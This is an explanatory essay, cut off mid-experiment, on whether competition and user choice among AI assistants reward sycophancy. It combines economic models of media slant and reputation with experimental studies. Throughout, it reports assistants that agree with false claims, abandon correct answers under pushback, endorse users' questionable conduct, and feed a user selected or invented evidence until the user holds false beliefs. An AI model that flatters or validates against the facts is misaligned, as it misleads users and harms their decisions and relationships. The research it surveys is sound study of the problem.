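# Does User Choice Among Competing AI Assistants Select for Flattery?

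## The question and the steps by which user choice could reward flattery

Sycophancy in an AI assistant is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, through agreement, validation or praise, when the facts or the users' interests do not warrant it. Flattery, in the strict sense of unearned praise, is one form of it. AI assistants are chat programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program that its maker first trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, and then trained further to give useful answers. People consult assistants about work, money, health and quarrels. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026.

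A user who dislikes one assistant can switch to another, and companies tend to keep the versions that users rate well and come back to. This pressure normally improves a product, but if people like hearing that they are right, it could also make assistants more sycophantic without anyone at the company intending it. That outcome depends on several steps, any of which could fail.

### What counts as sycophancy

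In a 2021 piece on the risks of AI training, Cotra described sycophants as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". A year later, Perez and colleagues observed that language models tended to repeat users' preferred answers back to them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to these two works the later popular definition of sycophancy as giving answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth.

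The simplest case is agreement with a false claim. A user writes that Nice is the capital of France and asks for a weekend plan for the capital, and the assistant plans a weekend in Nice. Assistants also abandon correct answers when users push back. For example, an assistant correctly says that water boils at 100°C at sea level, the user replies "Are you sure? I think it's 90", and the assistant accepts 90. *PARROT* (2025), a paper on how well models stay accurate under pressure, reports that Sharma and colleagues found both behaviours in the major assistants.

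Validation of a person's conduct is harder to assess, because there is often no fact to check. For example, a user might admit to secretly reading a partner's messages and be told that anyone would have done the same. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, call this social sycophancy. They tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. A model can even please users by contradicting them, since someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be hoping to hear the opposite.

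An assistant can also flatter through praise, such as by calling a user's mediocre business plan exceptional. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work rather than the user's character or intelligence.

These forms can vary independently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours, so a company might remove the compliments but leave the one-sided advice, which seems to matter more. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of arguments on the user's side predicted a chatbot's effect on people's decisions better than flattering language did.

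Sycophancy differs from warmth and from agreement with a user who is right. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three conditions, all of which must hold. The user gives some cue, such as a belief, a preference or a self-image. The answer shifts toward that cue. The shift makes the answer a worse guide to the truth, for instance by dropping a needed correction or leaving out relevant alternatives. Kindness to a grieving user meets the first two conditions but not the third, as does a change of mind after the user supplies good evidence. For factual questions, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* counts agreement as sycophantic only where the model gives the right answer to the same question asked neutrally. Without this check, a researcher may mistake ignorance for deference.

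Human sycophants usually want something, such as a promotion. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system has no such motive, and that its sycophancy comes from training data and the goals developers set. This matters less here than it may seem, because selection works on behaviour, whatever its cause.

### Three routes from users' choices to a model's behaviour

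The most visible way user choice could reward flattery is through users switching from one provider to another. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed active users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete data, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and the average was nearly three. The survey recruited from technology forums and professional networks, so the figure for the general public is probably lower. Some users also have reasons not to switch. One participant in the interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for his hobbies because it already knew about his love of birds and teaching another assistant was too much bother. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) leaves open whether people who use a single assistant do so because of its quality or because they are locked in.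 The more users are locked in, the less switching can reward any trait in an assistant, including sycophancy.

It is also hard to tell from outside how much users switch between assistants, because estimates of market share depend heavily on what the analyst counts. *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in which ChatGPT's share of the assistant market fell below half for the first time in 2026, to 46.4% at the end of May. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives it over 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots that September.

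User choice could also reward flattery through the company's decision about which version to release. To decide, companies usually run an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how the groups behave. Because the groups are random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that in these tests the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. One pattern companies care about is retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent in the product, but says the company watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. That inference is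 reasonable, but people also return to places where they feel appreciated, and a retention figure cannot separate the two reasons.

The remaining route is training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines many signals into the score, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Some of this information comes from ratings that users click. Some can come from a preference model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would pick, and then scores new answers without anyone looking at them. Suppose that people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100. The preference model learns to score agreement slightly higher. Training repeats this small advantage across a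 vast number of answers, so a slight preference among raters can become a firm habit in the assistant. Sharma and colleagues linked sycophancy to this sort of signal. OpenAI accepts that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, having used more of it in an April 2025 update that it withdrew within days.

Ratings are also a more precise signal than retention because each thumbs-up applies to a single answer. An A/B test of retention compares whole versions, so it can't separate the effect of a change in sycophancy from the effects of everything else that changed.

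### A worked example

Take two invented assistants, A and B, that share a fixed group of users. B is the more flattering one, and suppose that for this reason alone it holds on to people better: each month 10% of A's users move to B, and 8% of B's users move to A. If A's share this month is *a*, its share next month is

0.90*a* + 0.08(1 − *a*) = 0.08 + 0.82*a*.

The shares stop changing when the two flows are equal, which happens when 0.10*a* = 0.08(1 − *a*). This gives *a* = 0.08/0.18, or about 44%, and leaves B with 56%. The starting point affects only how long the shares take to settle, because A's distance from 44% shrinks by 18% every month. From an even split, A falls to 46% after six months and 45% after a year. If A starts with 90% of the users, it has 49% a year later.

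Switching alone does rather little here. B gains share, but the more candid assistant keeps 44% of the users, and neither product has changed.

Now suppose that at every update, both companies test two versions that differ only in how agreeable they are. Each time, the more agreeable version loses half a percentage point fewer users a month, so the company ships it. No individual user could perceive that difference, but an A/B test can detect it. With 100,000 people in each group, half a point is nearly four times the standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance. After four updates, A loses 8% of its users a month instead of 10%, and B loses 6% instead of 8%. A's long-run share is now 6/14, or 43%, which is almost the same as before, so market shares alone would not reveal that both assistants have become four steps more sycophantic. A company without any rival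 could become more sycophantic in the same way, since people who give up on assistants altogether also lower its retention.

This argument depends on the more agreeable version keeping more users at every step. If people start to find the validation tiresome, the same tests will favour the less agreeable version, and the drift will stop or reverse. And if a version keeps more users because it makes fewer mistakes, selecting for retention improves the assistant.

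Real market shares also depend on which assistants new users choose. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* cites data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that ChatGPT had the lowest churn (the proportion of users who leave), at 25%, compared with 36% for both Claude and xAI's Grok. ChatGPT's share of daily users in the United States still fell from 57% to 42% in six months, while Gemini gained the most.

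### The conditions the argument needs

For user choice to select for sycophancy, five things have to be true:

1. Users prefer sycophantic answers.
2. Users cannot tell that the answers are sycophantic.
3. Users act on their preference when they choose an assistant, return to it or rate it.
4. Companies respond to those choices.
5. No opposing force is stronger. Candidates are visible errors, reputation, professional buyers and the law.

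These conditions are the test for every case that follows, and none of them is safe to assume. For example, the evidence is mixed on whether users prefer flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that participants were more willing to return to a sycophantic model than to one that was not. Conlon and Schwardmann offered participants an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one, and participants found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. Both results can be right, because the ordinary chatbot in the second experiment was already measurably sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to the level of validation that users like best.

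Some users clearly notice when an assistant flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed flattery in ChatGPT and then used it only for practical tasks. Many of them were convinced that OpenAI had built it in to hold their attention. A user who notices can discount what the assistant writes, much as, in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison, an employer discounts a transcript when every student gets an A. But noticing may not be enough. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people thought better of a computer that flattered them even when they recognised the flattery as insincere. Some clients also know they are getting a lenient verdict and want one. User choice can then select for flattery without any deception, so the second condition matters most where the person misled is also the one harmed.

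People choose assistants for many other reasons. Awan and colleagues found that ChatGPT attracted users with its interface, Claude with the quality of its answers and Grok with its content policy. EMARKETER reports that daily uninstalls of the ChatGPT app tripled after OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of Defense. Because of these other reasons, a mild preference for agreement may be hard to see in data on which assistants people switch to. An A/B test can still detect it, because randomisation spreads the other reasons evenly across both groups.

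Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and saw no clear rise in sycophancy over time. This is evidence against a steady increase, at least for the economic and social decisions the messages covered, but it doesn't explain why there was no clear rise. Companies may be limiting sycophancy, or their users may want no more of it than they already get.

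Competition can also work against flattery. Several of the people interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* checked important answers by asking another assistant the same question, and easy access to rivals helps expose mistakes when people do this. Reputation is probably a weaker check on flattery. Du and colleagues observe that human flattery often has an audience, which may ridicule it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot normally has one reader.

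### Why older professions are relevant

ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence on why its users stay. Other occupations have faced the same pressure to please clients for decades. Students rate their teachers, patients rate hospitals and can change doctors, and in many places drivers choose who inspects their cars. Some of these ratings are satisfaction scores that employers or governments use for pay, promotion or public comparison. Outsiders have studied what happened when the pressure grew or someone tried to weaken it, sometimes using records that do not depend on the client's opinion.

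Much of what these professionals provide is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Medical advice is the usual example, and an assistant's view of a marriage is surely another. But several of these professionals are also gatekeepers, who decide whether the client they serve gets something that others pay for or rely on, such as a sick note. Assistants seldom have that power, so the comparison needs care on three points.

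One difference between car inspections and AI assistants is who bears the harm. When a car that should fail its emissions test passes, the driver benefits and the people who breathe the exhaust are harmed. Bad advice from an assistant often harms the user, which gives the user a reason to want candour, though it can also harm others, such as the other person in a quarrel.

Another factor is how soon users notice errors. A user learns within seconds that an assistant's careless code does not run. But someone encouraged to leave a job may not realize for years that the advice was bad, and even then may blame the employer or the economy.

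The last factor is who pays. A patient whose insurer covers the bill has little financial reason to refuse an unnecessary treatment. Many people use assistants for free, others subscribe, and firms buy access for their staff. A firm that suffers from its employees' mistakes has more reason to test an assistant for accuracy than a person seeking reassurance does.

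## What economic models say about competition among advisers

Economists usually expect competition to improve a product because buyers leave sellers who serve them badly, but this works only if buyers can recognise bad service. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni sorted the qualities of a purchase by when the buyer can judge them. A shopper can judge a coat's colour before buying it and its warmth after wearing it. But a patient whose appendix has been removed feels much the same whether or not it was diseased, so the patient can't tell even afterwards whether the operation was needed, which makes it a credence good.

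These models mainly concern overselling by people who both diagnose a problem and earn money from fixing it, such as a mechanic who recommends a new gearbox. An AI assistant rarely sells the remedy, so it has less reason to oversell. But it can still benefit from users' ignorance, because people who can't tell whether advice is sound may choose an assistant by how pleasant its advice is to read, which they can judge at once.

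Competition can make advisers more honest or more pleasing, depending on what users want, what they find out and what the advisers gain. Economists have studied this most closely for newspapers.

### Readers who like to hear that they are right

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers enjoy news that fits their beliefs, and that newspapers can slant a story without printing anything false. Its example is a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and leaves out the earlier rate. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight" and reports only that unemployment inched up by 0.2 percentage points.

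In the model, readers dislike slant for its own sake, but they also dislike news that is far from what they believe. Both costs grow with the square of the distance. If *c* is the weight on the dislike of slant and *k* the weight on the taste for confirmation, the report that pleases a reader most is

(*c* × data + *k* × belief) / (*c* + *k*).

Suppose readers believe the economy is growing by 3%, but the data show 1%. If they dislike slant as much as they like confirmation, the report they like best gives the impression of 2% growth. If they dislike slant three times as much as they like confirmation, it gives the impression of 1.5%. If they don't care about confirmation, it gives the true figure of 1%.

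When all readers share a belief, a newspaper with no competitors prints exactly this ideal report and charges as much as readers will pay. Adding more newspapers drives the price to zero but leaves the slant unchanged. Competition is working normally here, since readers get the product they like best for less money.

When readers disagree with one another, competition makes each newspaper more slanted. A single newspaper aims at the middle if opinions aren't too far apart. Two rivals move away from each other, because newspapers with similar views would have to compete on price. If readers' beliefs run from −1 to 1, the rivals slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, which is beyond the beliefs of their most extreme readers. This last result depends on price competition, so it probably matters less for assistants that people use for free.

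But division among readers also has a benefit. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine a conscientious reader who reads two newspapers. If each newspaper slants its coverage by leaving out the facts that favour the other side, this reader can still recover all the facts. They suggest that coverage of the Monica Lewinsky affair worked this way, with the left-wing press collecting whatever excused President Clinton and the right-wing press whatever condemned him. If both newspapers slant in the same direction, the reader learns no more from both than from the less slanted one alone.

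This remedy is weaker for AI assistants than for newspapers, because a newspaper prints one edition for everyone, whereas an assistant answers each user separately. Each user is then like a town in which everybody shares one belief, and the model predicts slant toward that belief however many companies compete. Someone who puts the same question to two assistants may therefore get two answers slanted the same way. She could get opposite slants by telling one assistant that an opinion is her own and telling the other that it belongs to someone she is arguing with.

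People can also use several assistants without comparing them. Most of the people Awan and colleagues surveyed used several, but they tended to use different assistants for different tasks.

### Reputation among users who only want the truth

Slant can arise even if no reader wants their beliefs confirmed. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) assume that readers care only about learning the truth but don't know how good a source is. A good source always knows the truth and reports it. A normal source has evidence that is right more often than not, and it can report anything. Readers judge the source by its reports, and the source profits when they think it is good.

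An example with invented numbers shows the problem. A user is 80% sure of a claim X and asks an adviser about it. A good adviser is always right, a poor one is right 60% of the time, and she considers both types equally likely. If both answer honestly, the good adviser will say "X" with probability 80%. The poor adviser will say it with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%, by being right when X is true or wrong when it is false. The user can then calculate the chance that the adviser is good from the answer she gets, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence.

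| Answer | Chance that a good adviser gives it | Chance that a poor adviser gives it | Chance that the adviser is good, given the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | 80% | 56% | 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.56) = 59% |
| "Not X" | 20% | 44% | 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.44) = 31% |

An honest adviser therefore loses credibility by contradicting her, even though her reasoning is perfect. Disagreement is also more informative than agreement, since it should lower her confidence in X from 80% to 50%, while agreement should raise it only to 94%.

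This gives a poor adviser a reason to agree too often. Gentzkow and Shapiro study sources whose evidence is stronger than the reader's opinion, so suppose the poor adviser is now right 90% of the time. If honest, it says "X" 74% of the time, still less often than a good adviser does. If nobody ever learns the truth, then in the most informative equilibrium (where no one gains by changing only their own behaviour), the poor adviser says "X" in 23% of the cases where its evidence points the other way. That raises its total to 80%, the same as a good adviser's, so its answers no longer reveal that it is poor.

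A modest chance that the user will learn the truth is enough to stop a poor adviser from agreeing against its own evidence. When poor advisers are honest and nobody checks, an adviser that says "X" ends up with a standing of 52% and one that says "not X" with 43%, so agreeing is worth about 8.5 points. If the truth does come out, an adviser that was wrong falls to zero, because good advisers never err, and one that was right rises to 53%. In that case, an adviser whose evidence makes it 90% sure of "not X" can expect to gain 42 points by being honest. If the value it places on its standing is proportional to these percentages, honesty is the better choice once the chance of a check is above about 17%. The threshold is about 30% for an adviser that began as confident in X as the user, and so trusts its contrary evidence less.

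In this model, competition reduces slant because rivals correct each other. When one outlet breaks a story, the others learn the truth and report it to protect their own reputations. With more rivals, a reader is more likely to see a correction, and with enough of them the slant disappears. If one owner controls all the outlets, adding more changes nothing, since they all confirm each other's reports. The argument depends on rivals seeing the original report. Conversations with an assistant are private, so a rival company can't correct an answer unless the user takes the question to its assistant too.

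Gentzkow and Shapiro offer several pieces of evidence that reports are less slanted when people can quickly check them. When American weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Weather may be a special case, because people act on forecasts and so want them to be accurate. Football predictions are a better test, since fans care a lot about the results but usually have little at stake. Sports editors at the *New York Times* showed no overall favouritism toward the two New York teams between 1994 and 2000, picking the Giants more often than average and the Jets less often. The evidence on competition itself is weaker. Television news treated the two main candidates in the 2000 presidential election more evenly in more competitive markets, but those markets may have differed in other ways.

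The incentive to slant also depends on the audience. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that a source with equal numbers of readers on both sides of a question has to report honestly, because slanting loses it as much standing with one side as it gains with the other. An assistant that answers each user in private has no such mixed audience. Two rival sources that divide the readers between them can each slant toward their own side, although there is also an equilibrium in which both report honestly.

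In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of the media, readers enjoy slant and would miss it, whereas in Gentzkow and Shapiro's, slant can leave everyone worse off, including the firm, which may earn more if it is forced to be truthful. It is hard to tell from users' behaviour which theory fits AI assistants better. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted sycophantic AI models more and rated their answers as higher in quality. People would respond this way if they enjoyed agreement, but also if they sincerely took agreement as a sign of competence.

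The reputation effect also depends on how users reward an adviser. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a person who consults two speakers and then chooses between them, and finds that this choice can remove the speakers' incentive to slant what they say toward the person's prior beliefs. So a user who compares two assistants and picks one may create better incentives than a user who only forms an opinion of each.

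### When providers care about what users do

More optimistically, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that several AI providers can together serve a user almost as well as one provider that shares the user's goals, even when none of them does.

The game has three stages. First, each provider commits to a rule for answering, as a company does when it releases a version of its model. Second, the user learns these rules and decides how to question the assistants. Third, she takes an action, such as prescribing a drug, and everyone receives a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on her action and on the facts.

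The result needs one condition, which is that the user's interests lie within the span of the providers' aims. In mathematical terms, it must be possible to choose weights *w*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *b*, so that

| *w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *b* − *u* | ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. Here *u* is the user's payoff, *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the providers' payoffs, and ε is the largest error allowed. Suppose that two drug companies sponsor medical assistants. Each wants patients to recover, but values a prescription for its own drug 0.3 higher and one for its rival's drug 0.3 lower. Neither assistant is trustworthy, but the average of the two companies' payoffs is exactly the doctor's aim, because the biases cancel.

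Under this condition, the user's payoff in every equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. The theorem requires no further assumption if she evaluates all the assistants and then uses only the best one. If she consults all of them, it requires one more, which holds, for instance, when an aligned assistant could tell her enough to identify her best action.

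The proof of that second case is by contradiction. Suppose the user were doing worse than the theorem allows. Any provider could then switch to the answers that serve her best, and she would choose that provider and take the same actions whichever provider had switched. In equilibrium no provider gains from switching, so the switch can't raise the weighted average of their payoffs. That average follows the user's own payoff to within ε, so the switch can't raise her payoff by more than 2ε, which contradicts the supposition.

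The theorem offers little protection against sycophancy, because its condition fails if every provider gains from pleasing users in the moment. Take a user who has quarrelled with her sister. Apologising is worth 1 to her and standing firm is worth 0, but standing firm feels better, and satisfied users come back. Suppose one provider gets 0.4 if she apologises and 0.6 if she stands firm, and another gets 0.3 and 0.8. Every weighted average of these payoffs ranks standing firm higher, because both providers are biased in the same direction, whereas the drug companies' biases pointed in opposite directions and cancelled. Even the closest average differs from her own payoffs by 0.6, so the theorem guarantees her only 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, which is less than she would get from either choice.

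Small shared biases do less damage. With an error of 0.05, the user loses at most 0.1. The condition could also hold if some provider lost money whenever it wrongly gratified a user. This might happen to a provider whose customers are employers that measure results.

Even this example makes the theorem seem more applicable than it is, because it treats the gain from pleasing the user as a gain from her action. Providers in the model care only about what the user goes on to do and earn nothing from being chosen, so the model leaves out the pressure to keep customers. It also assumes that users pick the assistant that serves them best, which buyers of a credence good can't do.

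Collina and colleagues tested how often the condition might hold. In one experiment, they gave a language model a prompt for making ethical judgements and had the prompt reworded 100 times. A weighted combination of the reworded versions matched the original better than any single version did. Combining versions helps when their errors scatter around the right answer. But sycophancy, which Cheng and colleagues found across the leading models, pushes answers in the same direction, so adding more models would not average it out.

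The follow-up paper *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to many users with different interests. It compares providers that can adapt their answers to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same model. With personalisation, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned assistant, provided a version of the span condition holds for each of them. If everyone gets the same model, an equilibrium can exist in which the assistants reveal almost nothing useful, because a provider may withhold information from all users to keep some of them from acting on it.

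This seems to contradict the media models, in which giving each user a separate answer removes a check on slant, but the models start from different assumptions. If users can recognise good advice, a company that adapts its answers to each user has to compete by helping that user. Adapting lets the company please each user more precisely if they can only recognise pleasant advice.

### Whether users can correct for a bias they know about

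A user who knows that an assistant tends to agree might discount its agreement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests this by simulating a perfectly rational user. She starts undecided between two hypotheses, only one of which is true. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. The chatbot then answers either impartially, by reporting one of them at random, or sycophantically, by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up. She updates her belief before the next round.

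Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. When every answer was sycophantic, it happened in half the conversations. Even a chatbot that gave one sycophantic answer in ten raised the rate significantly for a user who did not suspect sycophancy.

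A user who knew about the bias tried to work out both the truth and how sycophantic the chatbot was. She was misled much less often than the unsuspecting user at every level of sycophancy, but when between 10% and 50% of answers were sycophantic, her risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Her risk declined at 60% and above because a chatbot that agrees so often is easy to detect, so moderate sycophancy is more dangerous than heavy sycophancy for an informed user.

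Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth did not solve the problem either, because it could still choose which true facts to mention, as the newspapers did with the unemployment figures. A truthful sycophant misled the informed user more often than one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selective facts are harder to detect. Real cases also suggest that suspicion may not be enough to protect users. Eugene Torres, an accountant who became convinced through conversations with a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe, came to suspect that it was sycophantic but continued to spiral into delusion.

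The simulated user's only source of information is the chatbot, so she is more vulnerable than most people. Sycophantic answers can also contain useful information. The chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested was sycophantic, but the average participant's behaviour became less polarised after talking to it.

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds competition to the problem of learning whom to trust. It models shopping platforms that exaggerate how well their products suit a user. This resembles sycophancy in that an attractive claim wins customers without improving what they receive. If nobody tracks past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect match, so the claims carry no information and users do no better than by choosing at random.

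Keeping a record for each platform limits the loss, but users have to make bad purchases to build that record. Suppose that a user's usual platform is worth 0.5 to her. She gains access to 19 others, of which one is worth 1 and the rest nothing, and all 20 claim to be perfect. Zheng and colleagues' bound implies that she averages at most 0.15 over her first ten purchases, even though one of the new platforms is better than her usual one. In their model, the number of purchases needed to guarantee that she benefits grows in proportion to the number of platforms. The model also assumes that she learns the true value of whatever she buys, but people who ask for advice often don't find out how good it was.

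### The variables that decide the outcome

Finding out whether advice was right matters most when users want accurate advice, and the timing matters too. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a check only helps keep an adviser accurate if it arrives before the user judges the adviser. People usually click thumbs-up or thumbs-down right after reading an answer. Advice whose results will be obvious in a month is still a credence good when the user clicks, so a company that trains on those clicks gets little benefit from the later evidence. Retention over several months would reflect more of that evidence, at least for mistakes that users trace back to the assistant.

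Consulting several advisers helps if their biases differ or if one of them exposes another's mistakes. The number of companies in the market is a poor guide to whether either condition holds. Ten assistants that are all biased toward the user's opinion check one another less than two with opposing biases.

Whether better information would help depends on how strongly users want confirmation. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers already know how slanted each newspaper is and buy it anyway, so warning them would change nothing. If assistants' users are like this, competing assistants will supply the sycophancy they want. Experiments that let people choose between chatbots can measure this preference directly.

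None of these models includes a third party harmed by the advice. When advice harms someone else, as a lenient emissions test does, advisers can compete to be known as lenient. Proof of the truth then restrains them only if it reaches someone with a reason to punish them.

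## Experiments in which people choose between chatbots

In the newspaper models, competition leads papers to slant their coverage when readers enjoy hearing that they are right. Several research teams have tested whether AI users share this taste by giving people chatbots that differ in sycophancy and recording which they rate higher or would rather use again. The findings seem to conflict at first. People preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that disapproved of them or stayed neutral, but they did not like an ordinary chatbot any better when researchers made it more sycophantic.

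### A chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 language models with people. Besides the 2,000 Reddit disputes, they used 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements about questionable acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Reddit users and professional columnists who had answered the same requests for advice endorsed what the asker had done or planned in 39% of cases. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models also endorsed 47% of the questionable acts.

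The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This number appears to be the average gap in percentage points across the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). If so, it understates the difference on ordinary requests for advice, where the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did. But the rates for advice and for questionable acts count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave a clear verdict on about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, and otherwise stayed neutral or answered without judging what the person had done.

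The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes in which the forum had blamed the poster. Some read a reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o that sided with the poster, and the rest read a rewritten reply that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

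After one conversation about their own conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received the sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

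People nevertheless rated answers from the version that had this effect 9% to 15% higher in quality. In both the live chats and the first imagined experiment, they also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions about 13% higher, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats. Participants only stated an intention to return, and each saw only one version, so nobody chose between the two.

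The 13% figure probably overstates what an honest assistant would lose. The sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do, so it was close to an ordinary product. Its rival was unusual because it condemned the user whatever the facts. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, explaining that people often read neutral replies as approval.

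### A choice among sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions

For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice and discuss it briefly with three chatbots labelled A, B and C. All three ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions to support the user's views. A neutral one wrote ordinary replies, and a second step removed any validating language from them. The third had a hidden instruction to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. Participants then picked the chatbot they would most like to keep talking to.

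People chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the order in which they tried the chatbots nor the topic made a significant difference. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say they chose it because it understood them best, but no more likely to cite useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

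This is good evidence that many people prefer affirmation to neutrality when they discuss their own lives. But 45.4% chose one of the other two, so an assistant that did not flatter would still have had a substantial market. The experiment also left out the most familiar option, an unmodified chatbot. Ordinary models already tend to side with the user, so the researchers had to remove validation to make the neutral version. People who chose against it may have missed the amount of validation they were used to.

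A three-week study in the same project, with 1,364 participants, tested whether the appeal lasts. Three groups each talked to one of the chatbots in 12 sessions, and a fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that validation could do harm. Throughout the study, people with the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with either of the other versions. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, fastest with the sycophantic version, although the chatbot remembered nothing from one session to the next.

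Users therefore showed no sign of tiring of validation. Such fatigue is one thing that could stop selection from favouring it. By the end, users were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the sycophantic chatbot as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral version, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, although they spent as much time with others.

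The study's dropout rate is a rough measure of retention. About 16% of those assigned a chatbot failed to complete all 12 sessions. Although the sycophantic chatbot pleased people more, the dropout rate did not differ significantly among the three versions. However, participants earned a bonus for finishing, which gave them a reason to stay with a chatbot they might otherwise have abandoned.

The comparison with a neutral chatbot also casts some doubt on how much of the harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from validation. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues measured a different outcome, willingness to make repairs, but part of the gap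 they found may have arisen because the disapproving chatbot persuaded people to apologise.

### Adding sycophancy to an ordinary chatbot

Companies deciding on an update already have a somewhat sycophantic product and rarely choose between validation and condemnation. The relevant question is whether users would like slightly more sycophancy, which Conlon and Schwardmann tested with 1,510 participants in March 2026.

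Each participant faced 10 of 30 decisions that economists commonly study, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. Most of the decisions affected what participants earned. After reading about a decision, they reported which way they were leaning. They then decided, either alone or after talking to one of two chatbots for about three minutes. One chatbot had a prompt that imitated the style of consumer products such as ChatGPT. The other had the same prompt plus an instruction to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward.

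In the more sycophantic version, which had the extra sentence, 77% of the arguments the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 62% in the ordinary version. Participants did not know about the difference. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later conversation. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect, so everyone had some reason to answer sincerely.

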